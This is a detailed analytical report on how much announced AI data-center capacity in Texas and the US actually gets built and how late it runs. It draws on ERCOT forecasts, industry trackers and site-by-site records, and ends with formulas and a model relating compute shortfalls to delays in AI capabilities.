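A site may draw only half of its approved power because its owner has installed only half of the equipment, in which case the promised compute is missing. The owner may also have requested spare capacity for later, or filled the site with chips that rarely all run at full power. ERCOT doesn't need to tell these cases apart, because the effect on the grid is the same. Its *March TAC Report* (2026) adds up each site's highest draw in a month and treats the total as the amount of approved load in operation,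 so a fully equipped data center approved for twice the power it draws counts as half in operation.

Anyone estimating AI compute has to keep the steps separate:

power drawn = power announced × share built × share of built capacity in use

ERCOT's 49.8% should most likely be applied last, as the share of built capacity that a campus draws at its peak. Suppose a company announces 1,000 MW and a forecaster expects 80% of it to be built. The campus would have 800 MW of capacity and might draw about 400 MW at its peak. A forecaster who used 49.8% as the share built would expect only 498 MW of capacity. If they also used it to adjust for partial use, they would apply the same factor twice and get 248 MW.

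ERCOT may have made a similar mistake with officer-letter data centers. If it used power draw to judge whether 2024 loads were "in service", the 55.4% already accounts for partial use, and multiplying by 49.8% counts it twice. The multiplication is sound if ERCOT used connected capacity instead. ERCOT didn't say in its board presentation which measure it used.

Even as a usage rate, 49.8% may be wrong for a campus built to train AI models. Of the 54 sites that Rosenberg and colleagues studied, 13 were cryptocurrency mines and only 6 were large AI data centers. The delay between first drawing power and starting to compute also varied widely among those 6. The median was zero days, but the mean was 248, and the slowest quarter took 686 days or more.

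The officer-letter factor is already in use outside ERCOT. Utility Dive reports that Ascend Analytics, an energy consultancy, assumed a 55.4% "success rate" for proposed loads when it forecast a 2030 peak of 120 GW. ERCOT calculated that rate from officer-letter projects due in a single year, which it checked from about two months to just over a year after their due dates. The rate doesn't measure how many of those projects eventually opened, and it covers none of the gigawatt campuses that developers have promised for 2030.

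### Haircuts and stage gates

ERCOT's 2025 method is a haircut, which cuts every project of a given kind by the same percentage. The alternative is to count only projects that have passed set stage gates. In 2026 Texas had to choose between the two.

The unadjusted forecast had become implausible. In April 2026 ERCOT published a preliminary peak of 367.79 GW for 2032, more than four times the record at the time. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said the company believed this was "higher than expected future load growth", according to Utility Dive. The same forecast gave 112 GW for the summer of 2026, while ERCOT's own projection was 90.5 to 98 GW. The grid set a new record in July, but by late November the all-time peak was still only a little over 90 GW.

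State rules allowed ERCOT to ask for an adjustment based on "actual historical realization rates" or other credible, independent information, Texas Scorecard reported. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), a notice of its 18 May filing, gives two options. The first is a new discount. ERCOT would take the computing loads that utilities had reported in 2025 and expected to energize by 1 March 2026, and calculate the share that had done so. The notice gives no number for this rate, so it can't be compared directly with 49.8% and 55.4%.

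The definition is still better for studying construction because it measures whether projects were energized on schedule, whereas the 49.8% most likely describes power use after energization. It also covers only computing loads, while the 55.4% covers every kind of officer-letter load. But a project that a utility listed in 2025 and expected to connect by March 2026 was already close to completion, so its success is weak evidence about a campus that is due in 2031 and has no site yet. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly criticize the 2025 factors, which ERCOT took from projects due in 2022 to 2024 and applied to much later ones that face more chances of delay or cancellation.

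The second option was to use Batch Zero, a new process in which ERCOT studies large connection requests together instead of one at a time. It applies to loads of at least 75 MW. Vegas (2026), in *CEO Update*, described its steps:

1. ERCOT checks which projects are mature enough to enter.
2. It studies the whole system and works out how much power each project can have, and in which year.
3. Developers sign connection agreements, commit money and accept the amount and schedule that ERCOT has offered. ERCOT removes those that don't.
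4. ERCOT repeats the study with the committed projects only.
5. It turns the result into a plan for new power lines.

ERCOT first sorts the requests into three groups. Base load consists of mature projects that keep their full request without another study. Studied load must wait for ERCOT to determine how much the grid can serve. Excluded projects must apply to a later batch.

ERCOT recommended this option because it would produce a plan that utilities could build and the industry had scrutinized its criteria more. The commission agreed on 18 June and told ERCOT to base its forecast on the base-load group. According to ERCOT (2026), commissioners said this would ground planning in actual numbers.

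A haircut can get the total roughly right if new projects resemble the old ones, but it doesn't show which projects will be built. It also fails when the queue fills up with weaker projects, because the percentage stays the same. A stage gate accounts for that change because weak projects don't pass. But a simple count of the projects that pass treats them as certain and all others as worthless, even though some that pass will fail and some of the others will probably be open by 2032.

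### What Batch Zero found

In June ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW to qualify as base or studied load. By late July about 205 GW looked eligible, according to ERCOT (2026). Another 315 projects lacked a qualifying study, and 47 had a study but had not supplied the required computer model of how they would behave on the grid. ERCOT published a provisional sorting in September, which National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives as follows:

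| Group | Projects | Power requested | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 GW | 13% |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW | 26% |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 GW | 61% |

The first two groups add up to 194.3 GW. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* reported 191.8 GW for the same 362 projects, and an ERCOT executive warned that the numbers would change as ERCOT dealt with disputes. None of these projects had reached the third step, when developers have to commit money, so the totals are likely to fall.

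These figures show that a discount based on past projects can fit a new queue badly. Applying ERCOT's lowest 2025 factor for generation planning, 27.6%, to all 496.5 GW would give an expected demand of 137 GW. If developers built every base and studied project, and each drew 49.8% of its request, the demand would be only 97 GW. ERCOT never applied its factor to the whole queue. But more than half of the total comes from requests without any qualifying study, and a percentage based on projects due in 2022 to 2024 can't account for them.

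A forecaster can combine the two methods by giving each group its own realization rate. The rates below are invented because no one has yet followed a Texas batch to completion.

| Group | Power requested | Assumed share built | Expected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 66.4 GW | 80% | 53.1 GW |
| Studied load | 127.9 GW | 40% | 51.2 GW |
| Excluded | 302.2 GW | 5% | 15.1 GW |
| Total | 496.5 GW | | 119.4 GW |

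The excluded capacity is the group with the least evidence, but it is so large that the total would rise by 30 GW if developers built 15% of it instead of 5%.

A fair realization rate includes only projects whose dates have passed, so it can't be calculated from the whole queue. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the queue's total in April 2026 as 445.8 GW, of which 5.9 GW, or 1.3%, was energized. Most of the requests were for later years, up to 2033, so they were not yet due.

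Rosenberg and colleagues checked projects individually instead of applying a single percentage. They started mainly from publicly announced projects, which they considered more likely to succeed than the requests in ERCOT's queue. They looked for permits, satellite images and press reports, interviewed developers, and assigned each sampled site a likely opening year. They then extended the results to other announced sites in the ERCOT region. In their base case, installed capacity, including cryptocurrency mines, reaches 35.8 GW in 2027. Their low case, which adds delays of one to two years and some risk of failure, reaches only 19.4 GW that year. By 2030 the two cases are almost identical, at about 44.8 GW. Most of the uncertainty for these projects is therefore about the date, and a permanent 50% discount would be far too pessimistic about 2030.

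### The governor's audit

On 3 August, four days before ERCOT was due to finish sorting the projects, Governor Greg Abbott ordered it to verify data centers before letting them advance. The same day, ERCOT paused Batch Zero and approvals to energize data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists the exceptions: data centers under construction that already had approval to connect, those that generate their own power without needing the grid, and those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's territory.

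The audit has two parts. The first is a request for developers to prove that their projects are ready to build, for example with a lease or deed and permits. ERCOT had already planned to check this during the system-wide study, but now it had to finish the check first. The second is a survey of 461 large and medium data centers on topics such as water, energy, ownership and public subsidies.

KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects in the audit had responded by 3 December. ERCOT planned to complete the audit by 10 December and present its findings to the commission on 17 December. The response rate shows that developers are willing to answer questions, which is much easier than obtaining a site and permits. Outsiders may not learn much about individual campuses, because ERCOT asked the owners of more than 400 projects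 for permission to publish their answers and only six had agreed.

The verification also delays the projects it checks. By 28 November, almost four months into ERCOT's pause, there was no public sign that it had been lifted. ERCOT's 180-day delay is based on projects due in 2022 to 2024, when there was no such pause, so it is probably too short for a Texas data center that was waiting for approval in August 2026. Officials also said the pause could affect the long-term load forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

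### Records from other industries

The promised dates have arrived for very few gigawatt AI campuses, so a forecaster may want a larger reference class from another industry. Researchers have tracked announcements in three industries where developers also promised far more than they had built.

In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Adrian Odenweller and Falko Ueckerdt (2025) tracked 190 projects to make hydrogen with clean electricity. They compared each project's successive announcements over three years. Only 7% of the capacity that developers had announced for 2023 was finished on schedule. Some of the rest was only late, so the share eventually built will be higher than 7%.

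In *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage and the requirements of climate targets* (2024), Tsimafei Kazlou, Aleh Cherp and Jessica Jewell compared earlier plans for plants that capture carbon dioxide and store it underground with what operators built. The researchers found that almost 90% of the plans had failed, and used this record to judge plans for 2030. In one scenario the failure rate halves to about 45%, which raises the share of plans that succeed from roughly 10% to 55%, a more than fivefold increase. When most projects fail, even a slight improvement in new ones can change the forecast a lot.

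The longest record is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up*, an annual review of American power plants that have requested a grid connection. Its 2024 edition found that 19% of the projects that made requests from 2000 to 2018, with 14% of the capacity, were operating by the end of 2023. Every project had at least five years to open, and a typical plant that opened in 2023 had needed nearly five. A few slow projects may still open, but most of those not operating had dropped out.

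| Record | Promise | Cut-off | Realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green hydrogen | Capacity announced for 2023 | On schedule | 7% of capacity |
| Carbon capture | Earlier plans | After the plans had succeeded or failed | A little over 10% |
| US power plants | Grid requests from 2000–2018 | End of 2023 | 14% of capacity |
| Texas officer-letter loads | Load due in 2024 | February 2025 | 55.4% of load |

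The power-plant record is the most relevant to data centers that exist only as grid requests. Power-plant and data-center developers may have to wait for the same lines and substations, and both can enter a queue long before committing most of the money. Data-center developers also file duplicate requests, so the share of intended campuses that get built can be higher than the share of requests that lead to one. The comparison is much weaker for a campus already under construction, because its owner has far more to lose by withdrawing.

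Hydrogen projects struggled partly because few customers would pay what the hydrogen cost. A data center runs a similar risk unless a tenant such as OpenAI or Microsoft has already leased it and can pay. Carbon capture depended on public subsidies and on technology that few companies had used at full scale. AI companies pay for most of their data centers with private money and have built many smaller ones, although a campus of several gigawatts is new to everyone.

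Records of data centers are more encouraging. In the Federal Reserve data, developers abandoned 30% of large plans, so at most 70% will be built. For an announced campus of 1,000 MW, that rate gives an expected capacity of up to 700 MW, while the power-plant rate gives 140 MW. Because the choice of reference class makes such a difference, a forecaster should first find out whether the campus has a tenant, a signed grid agreement and a building under way, or only a place in the queue.

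## How late are AI data centers running in 2026?

Published estimates for 2026 range from almost no delay to half of all capacity arriving late. Analysts counted different projects and defined "late" differently, so averaging their estimates would mean little. Delays at the largest AI sites are more informative. Among five that Epoch AI expected to pass one gigawatt in the first seven months of 2026, the typical delay was about four months.

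### Who counted what

Most of these figures reached the public through news reports. SynMax, the satellite-monitoring company, gave its estimate to the Financial Times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) and Longport's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment* (2026) cover the range published by Sightline Climate, a data company. GlobalData, which keeps a database of construction projects, described its count in MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026). ServerNews (2026) and Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026) report the figures from two investment firms, Jefferies and Bernstein. The Week cites the Goldman Sachs estimate.

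| Who counted | Projects counted | What "late" meant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynMax, April | US data centers due in 2026 | At risk of delay, by over three months at major sites | Nearly 40% of projects |
| Sightline Climate, February | About 16 GW due in 2026 | Delayed or cancelled | 30–50% of capacity |
| Jefferies, mid-2026 | Sites due by the end of 2026 | Construction not started | About half of sites |
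| GlobalData, June | 583 projects announced in 2025 | Construction not started | 526 projects, or 90% |
| Goldman Sachs, October | Planned capacity | Not completed in the near term | About 50% of capacity |
| Bernstein, October | Planned US projects | Not credible | About 65% of the pipeline |

SynMax's estimate comes closest to measuring lateness. Its analysts look for cleared land and foundations in satellite images, then compare what they see with permits, public statements and interviews. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* defines a delay as a gap between progress on the ground and the expected opening date. That date comes either from what the owner told investors or from IIR Energy, SynMax's data partner, so a site can count as late against a date its owner never gave.

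SynMax also found several projects running ahead of public expectations, while owners had deferred about 4.5 GW to late 2027. It doubts many of the late-2027 dates. Half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, and many of the projects due in late 2027 are not clearing land that early.

Sightline's range is hard to reconcile with its own counts. It found 5 GW under construction and no sign of work on the other 11 GW. Even if half of the 16 GW runs late, the other 8 GW has to open on time, which is 3 GW more than Sightline found under construction. Axios gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months, so a building started after February would normally open in 2027. Either Sightline assumed it had missed some construction, or its range was too optimistic.

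In July, the energy intelligence firm Currence published the same figures of 16, 5 and 11 GW (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). Its estimate probably isn't independent evidence, because the figures hadn't changed in five months even though developers broke ground on a record amount of capacity that spring. Currence also reported that more than a quarter of the capacity expected in 2025, the only completed year covered here, missed its completion date, and that owners quietly postponed another 10% of projects.

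GlobalData's 90% figure is the weakest evidence of delays, even though it sounds the most alarming. MEED estimates that it takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build an AI data center, so a project announced in 2025 could still be on schedule in June 2026 without having broken ground. GlobalData's ratings are more useful. It considered 31 of the 526 projects highly likely to go ahead, 387 moderately likely and 108 unlikely. Another 149 projects announced in 2023 hadn't started either, which is much stronger evidence of delays.

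Bernstein's 65% figure, like the one from Goldman Sachs, reflects both delayed projects and abandoned ones, so it isn't the share of data centers running late in 2026.

### The objection from SemiAnalysis

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own forecasts of data-center construction, rejects the claim that half of 2026 capacity is in trouble. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) argues that the counts behind this claim include many projects that were never going to open in 2026. Many come from newcomers with no customer, permits or equipment on order. Data City, for example, was to be a 5 GW campus with 300 MW running in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site.

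Some databases also list the wrong amount of capacity. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced a 1.2 GW campus but promised only 50 MW of it for 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that listed the full 1.2 GW as due that year. The 50 MW looks likely to be late, since work on the building's shell had not started by June. A tracker that used the 1.2 GW figure would show 1,200 MW of delays instead of 50 MW.

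SemiAnalysis's main evidence is that its own forecast for North America at the end of 2026 was stable over six months. The forecast changed by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) build for themselves, and by less than 5% for colocation, where a developer builds the data center and leases it out.

These small changes don't show that projects are on time. If an owner promises a site for June and SemiAnalysis expects it in December, a December opening matches the forecast. The site is still six months late. Knuhtsen and colleagues say they discount newcomers' schedules and put speculative projects in 2028 or later, so their forecast already included considerable delay. They also claim to have correctly predicted that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, would have 1.7 GW active by the end of 2026. But they made that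 claim in June, when they could check the prediction only against the company's guidance.

Knuhtsen and colleagues' criticism of Sightline's construction count is stronger, though incomplete. They report that the top two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. But Sightline's 5 GW covered only projects due in 2026, and the hyperscalers' total may include buildings due later. Knuhtsen and colleagues also blame databases hastily built with AI coding tools, but don't show that Sightline's is one of them.

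They acknowledge that serious projects run late. One of their examples is a campus in New Jersey that the developer DataOne is building for Nebius, a neocloud (a young company that rents out AI computing power).

| Capacity | Promised in March 2025 | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 |
| 100 MW | End of 2025 | About 25 MW running by then |

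The realization rate at the end of 2025 was therefore about 25%. Suppliers delivered late, and fitting the mechanical and electrical equipment took much longer than putting up the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider 10 to 11 months for the first 50 MW very fast by industry standards. The project was late relative to DataOne's promise to deliver that building in four months. A forecaster using usual construction times would have expected it to take longer than it did.

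### What developers have started building

Cleanview (2026), a company that tracks American energy and data-center projects, reported in November that the United States had 65 GW of data-center capacity operating and 58 GW under construction. Its analysts count a project as under construction only when they see foundations or steel in satellite images, so cleared land alone isn't enough.

| Period | Capacity started | Buildings |
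|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | About 5 GW | Not given |
| April–June 2026 | 11.7 GW | 96 |
| July–September 2026 | 8.4 GW | 65 |
| October 2026 | 4.6 GW | Not given |

Very large buildings make these figures volatile. Three buildings, for Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, account for 1.6 GW of October's total. If work on them had begun a month earlier, third-quarter starts would have totaled 10 GW, and the fall from the second quarter would have been 14% instead of 28%. Even a fast build takes about a year, so these starts will mostly affect deliveries in 2027 and 2028 rather than 2026.

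Cleanview's count supports SemiAnalysis on how much construction was under way. Developers started building 38 GW in the year before the November count, so at least 20 GW of the 58 GW Cleanview counted was already under construction when Sightline published its report. Cleanview doesn't compare construction with promised dates, so it's unclear how much of that 20 GW was due in 2026.

The same figures give a rough estimate of completions. Cleanview says capacity under construction doubled in a year, which implies an increase of about 29 GW. If developers started 38 GW, about 9 GW must have opened or been abandoned. That would be three-quarters of the 12 GW of US capacity due in 2026, a figure Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute to Sightline. The estimate is fragile, because if capacity grew by 80% instead of doubling, the amount opened or abandoned would be 12 GW, and the two companies don't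 cover the same sites or exactly the same months. Still, it suggests that the shortfall in 2026 is less than half of the capacity due.

### Why 35% and near-normal delivery can both be right

Suppose the pipeline contains 100 GW. Of that, 20 GW is already under construction, and 95% of it will open roughly on time. The other 80 GW exists as announcements and grid requests, and developers will build 20% of it.

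20 × 0.95 + 80 × 0.20 = 19 + 16 = 35 GW

In a hypothetical example with invented shares, an analyst who looks at the whole pipeline, as Bernstein did, would call 35% of it credible, while one who follows only active construction would report 95%. A similar split could explain much of the gap between the published figures.

SemiAnalysis treats a project as past the riskiest phase once the developer has at least two, and preferably all three, of control of the land, a definite source of power and approved permits. Campuses past this phase can still be late, and Bernstein's 35% figure doesn't show by how much. To estimate that, a forecaster needs the dates of individual sites.

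### The record of eight large sites

Some starting dates in the table below come from the companies. The others are Epoch AI's November 2025 forecasts of when a site would reach 1 GW of total facility power, based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Current figures are Epoch AI's estimates of IT power from late November 2026, unless another date is given.

| Site | First date and size | Later revisions | Latest status | Slippage |
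|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis (SpaceX) | No advance date in Epoch's record; work began in April 2024 | Expanded after opening | 340 MW in June | Can't be measured |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceX) | 1 GW in February 2026 (Epoch, using the company's schedule) | Musk claimed 1 GW in January | 1,246 MW | 2–4 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1 GW in January 2026 (Epoch) | None found | 1,037 MW | 0–2 months |
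| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1 GW in July 2026 (Epoch) | OpenAI dropped an expansion to 2.1 GW | 824 MW | About 4 months |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | Operational in 2026 (Meta); 1 GW in May 2026 (Epoch) | Full size moved from late 2026 to 2028 (Epoch) | 676 MW | At least 6 months |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | First phase in January 2028 (Epoch) | Early 2028 (Epoch) | Under construction in September | None so far |
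| Shackelford County, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | First building in late 2026 (the developer) | More likely 2027 (SynMax) | Nothing running in July | A few months expected |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Operations in late 2026 (public schedule) | First half of 2027 (Oracle), then 2029 (SemiAnalysis) | Under construction | Two years or more expected |

Epoch AI's forecasts were for facility power, which is about 30% higher than IT power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports IT power at the site of 490 MW on 6 April and 946 MW on 15 June. That is about 640 MW and 1,230 MW of facility power, so the site passed 1 GW between those dates. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI put computing capacity on 23 March at about 84% of its present level. This implies slightly more than 1 GW of facility power, so the site reached 1 GW at most two months later than forecast.

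Epoch's November 2025 list also included a site Microsoft was building in Fayetteville, near Atlanta, which now has 636 MW of IT power, or roughly 830 MW in total. Three of the five sites have passed 1 GW, and the other two were still below that in late November. From shortest to longest, the delays are 0–2, 2–4, about 4, at least 6 and at least 8 months. The median is about four months, and it won't change however late the last two sites are.

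Five sites are a very small reference class. Epoch had also called the Microsoft site a borderline case, so that site may simply be smaller than expected. All five were well under construction when Epoch made its forecasts, so the four-month median would be far too short for a campus that still needs a power supply.

#### Colossus 1 and 2

Colossus 1 is the fastest project in the table. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, workers began converting an old Electrolux factory in late April 2024, and 100,000 chips were running on 2 September. The building already existed, and the company brought in mobile generators instead of waiting for a grid connection. Cleanview says operations began four months after the first generators arrived.

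Colossus 2 shows why outsiders check company claims against images. In January 2026, Musk announced that the site had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI's researchers could see about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI acknowledges that actual capacity can be twice its estimate, depending on fan speed, but even 700 MW would have been well short of 1 GW.

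SpaceX's filing to investors supports the lower figure. It lists a first cluster of about 110,000 processors with roughly 210 MW of compute power, then a second of similar size, which Epoch dates to April. An expansion with at least 220,000 more processors followed in June. The company therefore announced 1 GW three to five months too early, although it built the site faster than almost anyone else could have.

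In September 2026, Musk said he expected one batch of 220,000 processors to be working in early October and another in November. A similar batch in June had raised Epoch's estimate by 456 MW. Between June and late November, the estimate rose by only 300 MW, less than the June batch alone had added. This doesn't prove that the November batch was late, because new images may be slow to appear and Epoch may already have counted some of the October processors in June.

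#### Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta's Prometheus data center is on time if the announcement is read literally, but the expected date for the full site has slipped. Sandhu (2025), in *Meta plans massive AI data centres across the US*, reported that the "multi-gigawatt" data center would become operational in 2026, and part of it is running. In January 2026, Epoch expected more than 1,360 MW by late 2026, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). By October, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projected 1,022 MW of IT power, or about 1,330 MW in total, for the third quarter of 2028. If the January figure was also total facility power, roughly the same capacity is now due about 21 months later.

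Part of that change may come from Epoch correcting its estimates. In June it estimated that, at the end of May, Prometheus had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s, an older Nvidia processor that Epoch uses as a unit. Its October page listed only 536,000, and by late November the figure had risen to 770,000. Prometheus consists of tents, rented space and ordinary buildings, which makes it unusually hard to measure from above.

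The forecast for Hyperion has barely changed in ten months. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 1,632 MW of IT power for the first quarter of 2028. The site is still more than a year from opening, so any delay has had little time to show.

#### OpenAI's sites and the companies' denials

Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, opened the first two buildings 12 months after vertical construction began, the fastest timeline Cleanview had measured. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that four of the eight buildings were running and the rest were expected by the end of September. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now lists 824 MW of IT power, which is the full campus if the last two buildings did come online around 1 November.

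OpenAI had also planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, but decided to put that capacity at other locations. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site, where construction of a 450 MW building began in October. The 900 MW counts as attrition for OpenAI at Abilene, but as a change of tenant and some delay in a forecast of total AI capacity.

SynMax's April findings concerned two other Texas sites, in Shackelford and Milam counties, and the companies involved rejected the findings. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its build-out was on schedule. Oracle said the same of every data center it was developing for OpenAI. SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary building the Milam County site, said its project was on pace to be one of the fastest ever.

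The dispute over Shackelford County is partly about which date to use. Tom's Hardware gives the second half of 2026 for the entire 1.4 GW campus. Epoch AI expects the campus to be finished at the end of 2028, which would make it about two years late. But Vantage, the developer, had promised only the first of ten buildings for late 2026. SynMax thought this was possible but 2027 more realistic, which would make the delay a matter of months. Vantage's date is also only for handing the building to the tenant, who then has to install the chips. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* still listed no IT power online.

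Oracle could call its sites on time because it had already changed the schedule. MEED reports that in December 2025 Oracle moved several of OpenAI's delivery dates from 2027 to 2028, so a site that meets its new date would still be a year behind the old one. In June 2026 Oracle was telling investors to expect deliveries at Project Jupiter in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expected 2029 because the campus had no gas pipeline. Oracle has since issued a force majeure notice, which protects it financially if events outside its control delay or end the project.

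Regulatory filings gave October 2026 as the date for the first building at Milam County. A Financial Times report relayed by Hindustan Times that month said SB Energy had not yet completed any data centers. OpenAI originally said that Milam County and a smaller site in Ohio could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027, but Epoch now expects Milam County alone to take until the end of 2028.

### Microsoft's late suppliers

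In October 2026, Microsoft, which rents some of its computing capacity from neoclouds, reported spending $45.2 billion on equipment and leases from July to September, less than the roughly $50 billion it had expected. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, blamed late deliveries of third-party capacity, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN, APLD Stocks Drop After Microsoft Capex Falls Short*. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for calendar 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion.

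The cut is about 3% of the year's spending, while the shortfall in the quarter was about 10%. Hood expected spending to speed up in the second half of Microsoft's fiscal year as the late capacity arrives (Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*, 2026), so Microsoft treats most of this as delayed spending. An earlier cut in July, from $190 billion to $175 billion, came from a change in how Microsoft accounts for leases, not from construction (Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results*, 2026). Adding the two cuts together would make the reduction in spending from delays look four times as large as it was.

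A 3% cut fits SemiAnalysis's view that the total for a big hyperscaler changes little, but the delays look much larger for the suppliers. Microsoft didn't name the suppliers. Aterio, a research firm that studies satellite images, pointed to Nebius in New Jersey, where it thinks roughly 140 MW could be delayed until 2027, and to IREN, a former cryptocurrency miner that is building four data centers for Microsoft in Texas. ServerNews reports that one of the four, Horizon 4, still lacked backup generators and cooling on 21 October.

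Two weeks later, IREN confirmed a delay, moving a revenue target that depends on its new capacity from the end of the year to January, or possibly the end of February. According to CNA's *AI data center firm IREN delays Microsoft AI deliveries*, the company attributed the change to supplier timing and a new network design Microsoft had requested, and said it would pay no penalty. The redesign may well have caused some of the delay, but it wouldn't explain missing generators.

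Microsoft CFO Amy Hood has raised the issue of late third-party capacity on three earnings calls, according to UDN's *微軟砸數百億美元捧紅新雲端 如今退出部分建案 轉向擴建自家資料中心*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. She holds a weekly meeting to review when new capacity will start, and people who have attended say the neoclouds' dates are often questioned. Microsoft has also begun sending its own staff to suppliers' building sites.

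Microsoft has withdrawn from some delayed projects. Mehraj writes in *Microsoft tightens oversight of neocloud data center projects, Bloomberg News reports* that Microsoft left a deal for a data center near London being built by Nscale, another neocloud, after problems with the power connection delayed supply into the 2030s. Microsoft also gave up a preliminary arrangement to rent 1.35 GW from Nscale in West Virginia. Anthropic is now the customer for Nscale's campus there, where construction of a 720 MW building began in October.

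Anthropic can cancel its $45 billion agreement if Nscale misses its financing or delivery deadlines, according to Hindustan Times. Some other leases have similar clauses, so a developer that runs a few months late can lose its tenant and the income it needs to finish the project. Landlords and tenants can also agree on a later date. Cipher, a former cryptocurrency miner building a Texas data center for Anthropic's use, got more time from its tenant last autumn but had to agree to cover the first $359 million of any cost overruns.

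## How much does late compute delay a capability?

A late data center delays a capability only if the developer needs that center's compute to achieve it. The length of the delay then depends on how fast the developer's compute is growing, because a company that triples its compute every year makes up a shortfall sooner than one that doubles it. For OpenAI's March 2028 target, typical construction delays would cause a delay of about four months, with a range of one month to a year. This estimate assumes that OpenAI needs all the compute it plans to have by the end of 2027 to meet the target, but OpenAI hasn't said how much it needs.

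### Three delay formulas

Suppose a company has an amount of compute C today and plans to multiply it by G every year, reaching C × G^t after t years. Suppose also that the company gains a capability as soon as its compute reaches some fixed level. This assumption leaves out better algorithms, which can make up for missing hardware.

If every building opens d years late, the company reaches each level of compute d years late:

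delay = d

A second possibility is that only a share s of the planned compute exists on the target date, and that compute then grows from this lower level at the planned rate. The company reaches the level it had planned after x years, when s × G^x = 1. Solving for x gives:

delay = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(G)

With G = 3 and half of the compute missing, the delay is ln(2) ÷ ln(3) = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

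Reports that half of a year's capacity is late usually refer to new projects, so an estimate of the delay also has to count existing data centers. A company with 1 GW that plans to have 3 GW a year later needs to add 2 GW. If it adds only half of that, it ends the year with 2 GW, or two-thirds of the plan. At the planned growth rate of 3x per year, the delay is ln(1.5) ÷ ln(3) = 0.37 years, or about 4.4 months.

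Growth can also slow down for good, from G to g. A target h years away needs G^h times today's compute, and at the slower rate that takes h × ln(G) ÷ ln(g) years:

delay = h × (ln(G) ÷ ln(g) − 1)

A company that plans to reach a capability in two years by tripling its compute each year needs nine times its current compute. If its compute only doubles each year, it will take 3.17 years to get there, about 14 months longer than planned.

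| Target originally due in | Delay if half the compute is missing on that date | Delay if growth falls from 3 to 2 now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.6 months | 7 months |
| 2 years | 7.6 months | 14 months |
| 4 years | 7.6 months | 28 months |

Late buildings and slower yearly compute growth delay a capability by about the same amount when the target is one year away. For later targets, slower growth causes a much longer delay, so a forecaster looking at 2030 should care more about the yearly growth rate than about how many buildings missed their dates in 2026.

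The 7.6-month estimate also depends on compute growth returning to 3x per year. If the company can only double its compute each year after the shortfall, the divisor becomes ln(2), and catching up takes 12 months.

G should measure computing power, which can grow faster than electrical power. OpenAI's electrical capacity roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year, because newer chips do more work per watt. At G = 4, missing half of the compute delays a capability by six months.

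### A model that ties AI progress to compute

The formulas assume that a capability arrives at a fixed level of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues for a similar link between compute and an AI system's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, found that the 50% time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

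The model has two equations. The first is:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon and C is training compute. A measures the quality of the algorithms, so if A doubles, a developer needs half as much training compute for the same result. F can be any smooth function.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve, where dA/dt is the rate of improvement and ∝ means "is proportional to":

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

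E is the compute used for experiments. The constant λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how much harder each further percentage improvement becomes as algorithms get better. The equation has no term for research staff.

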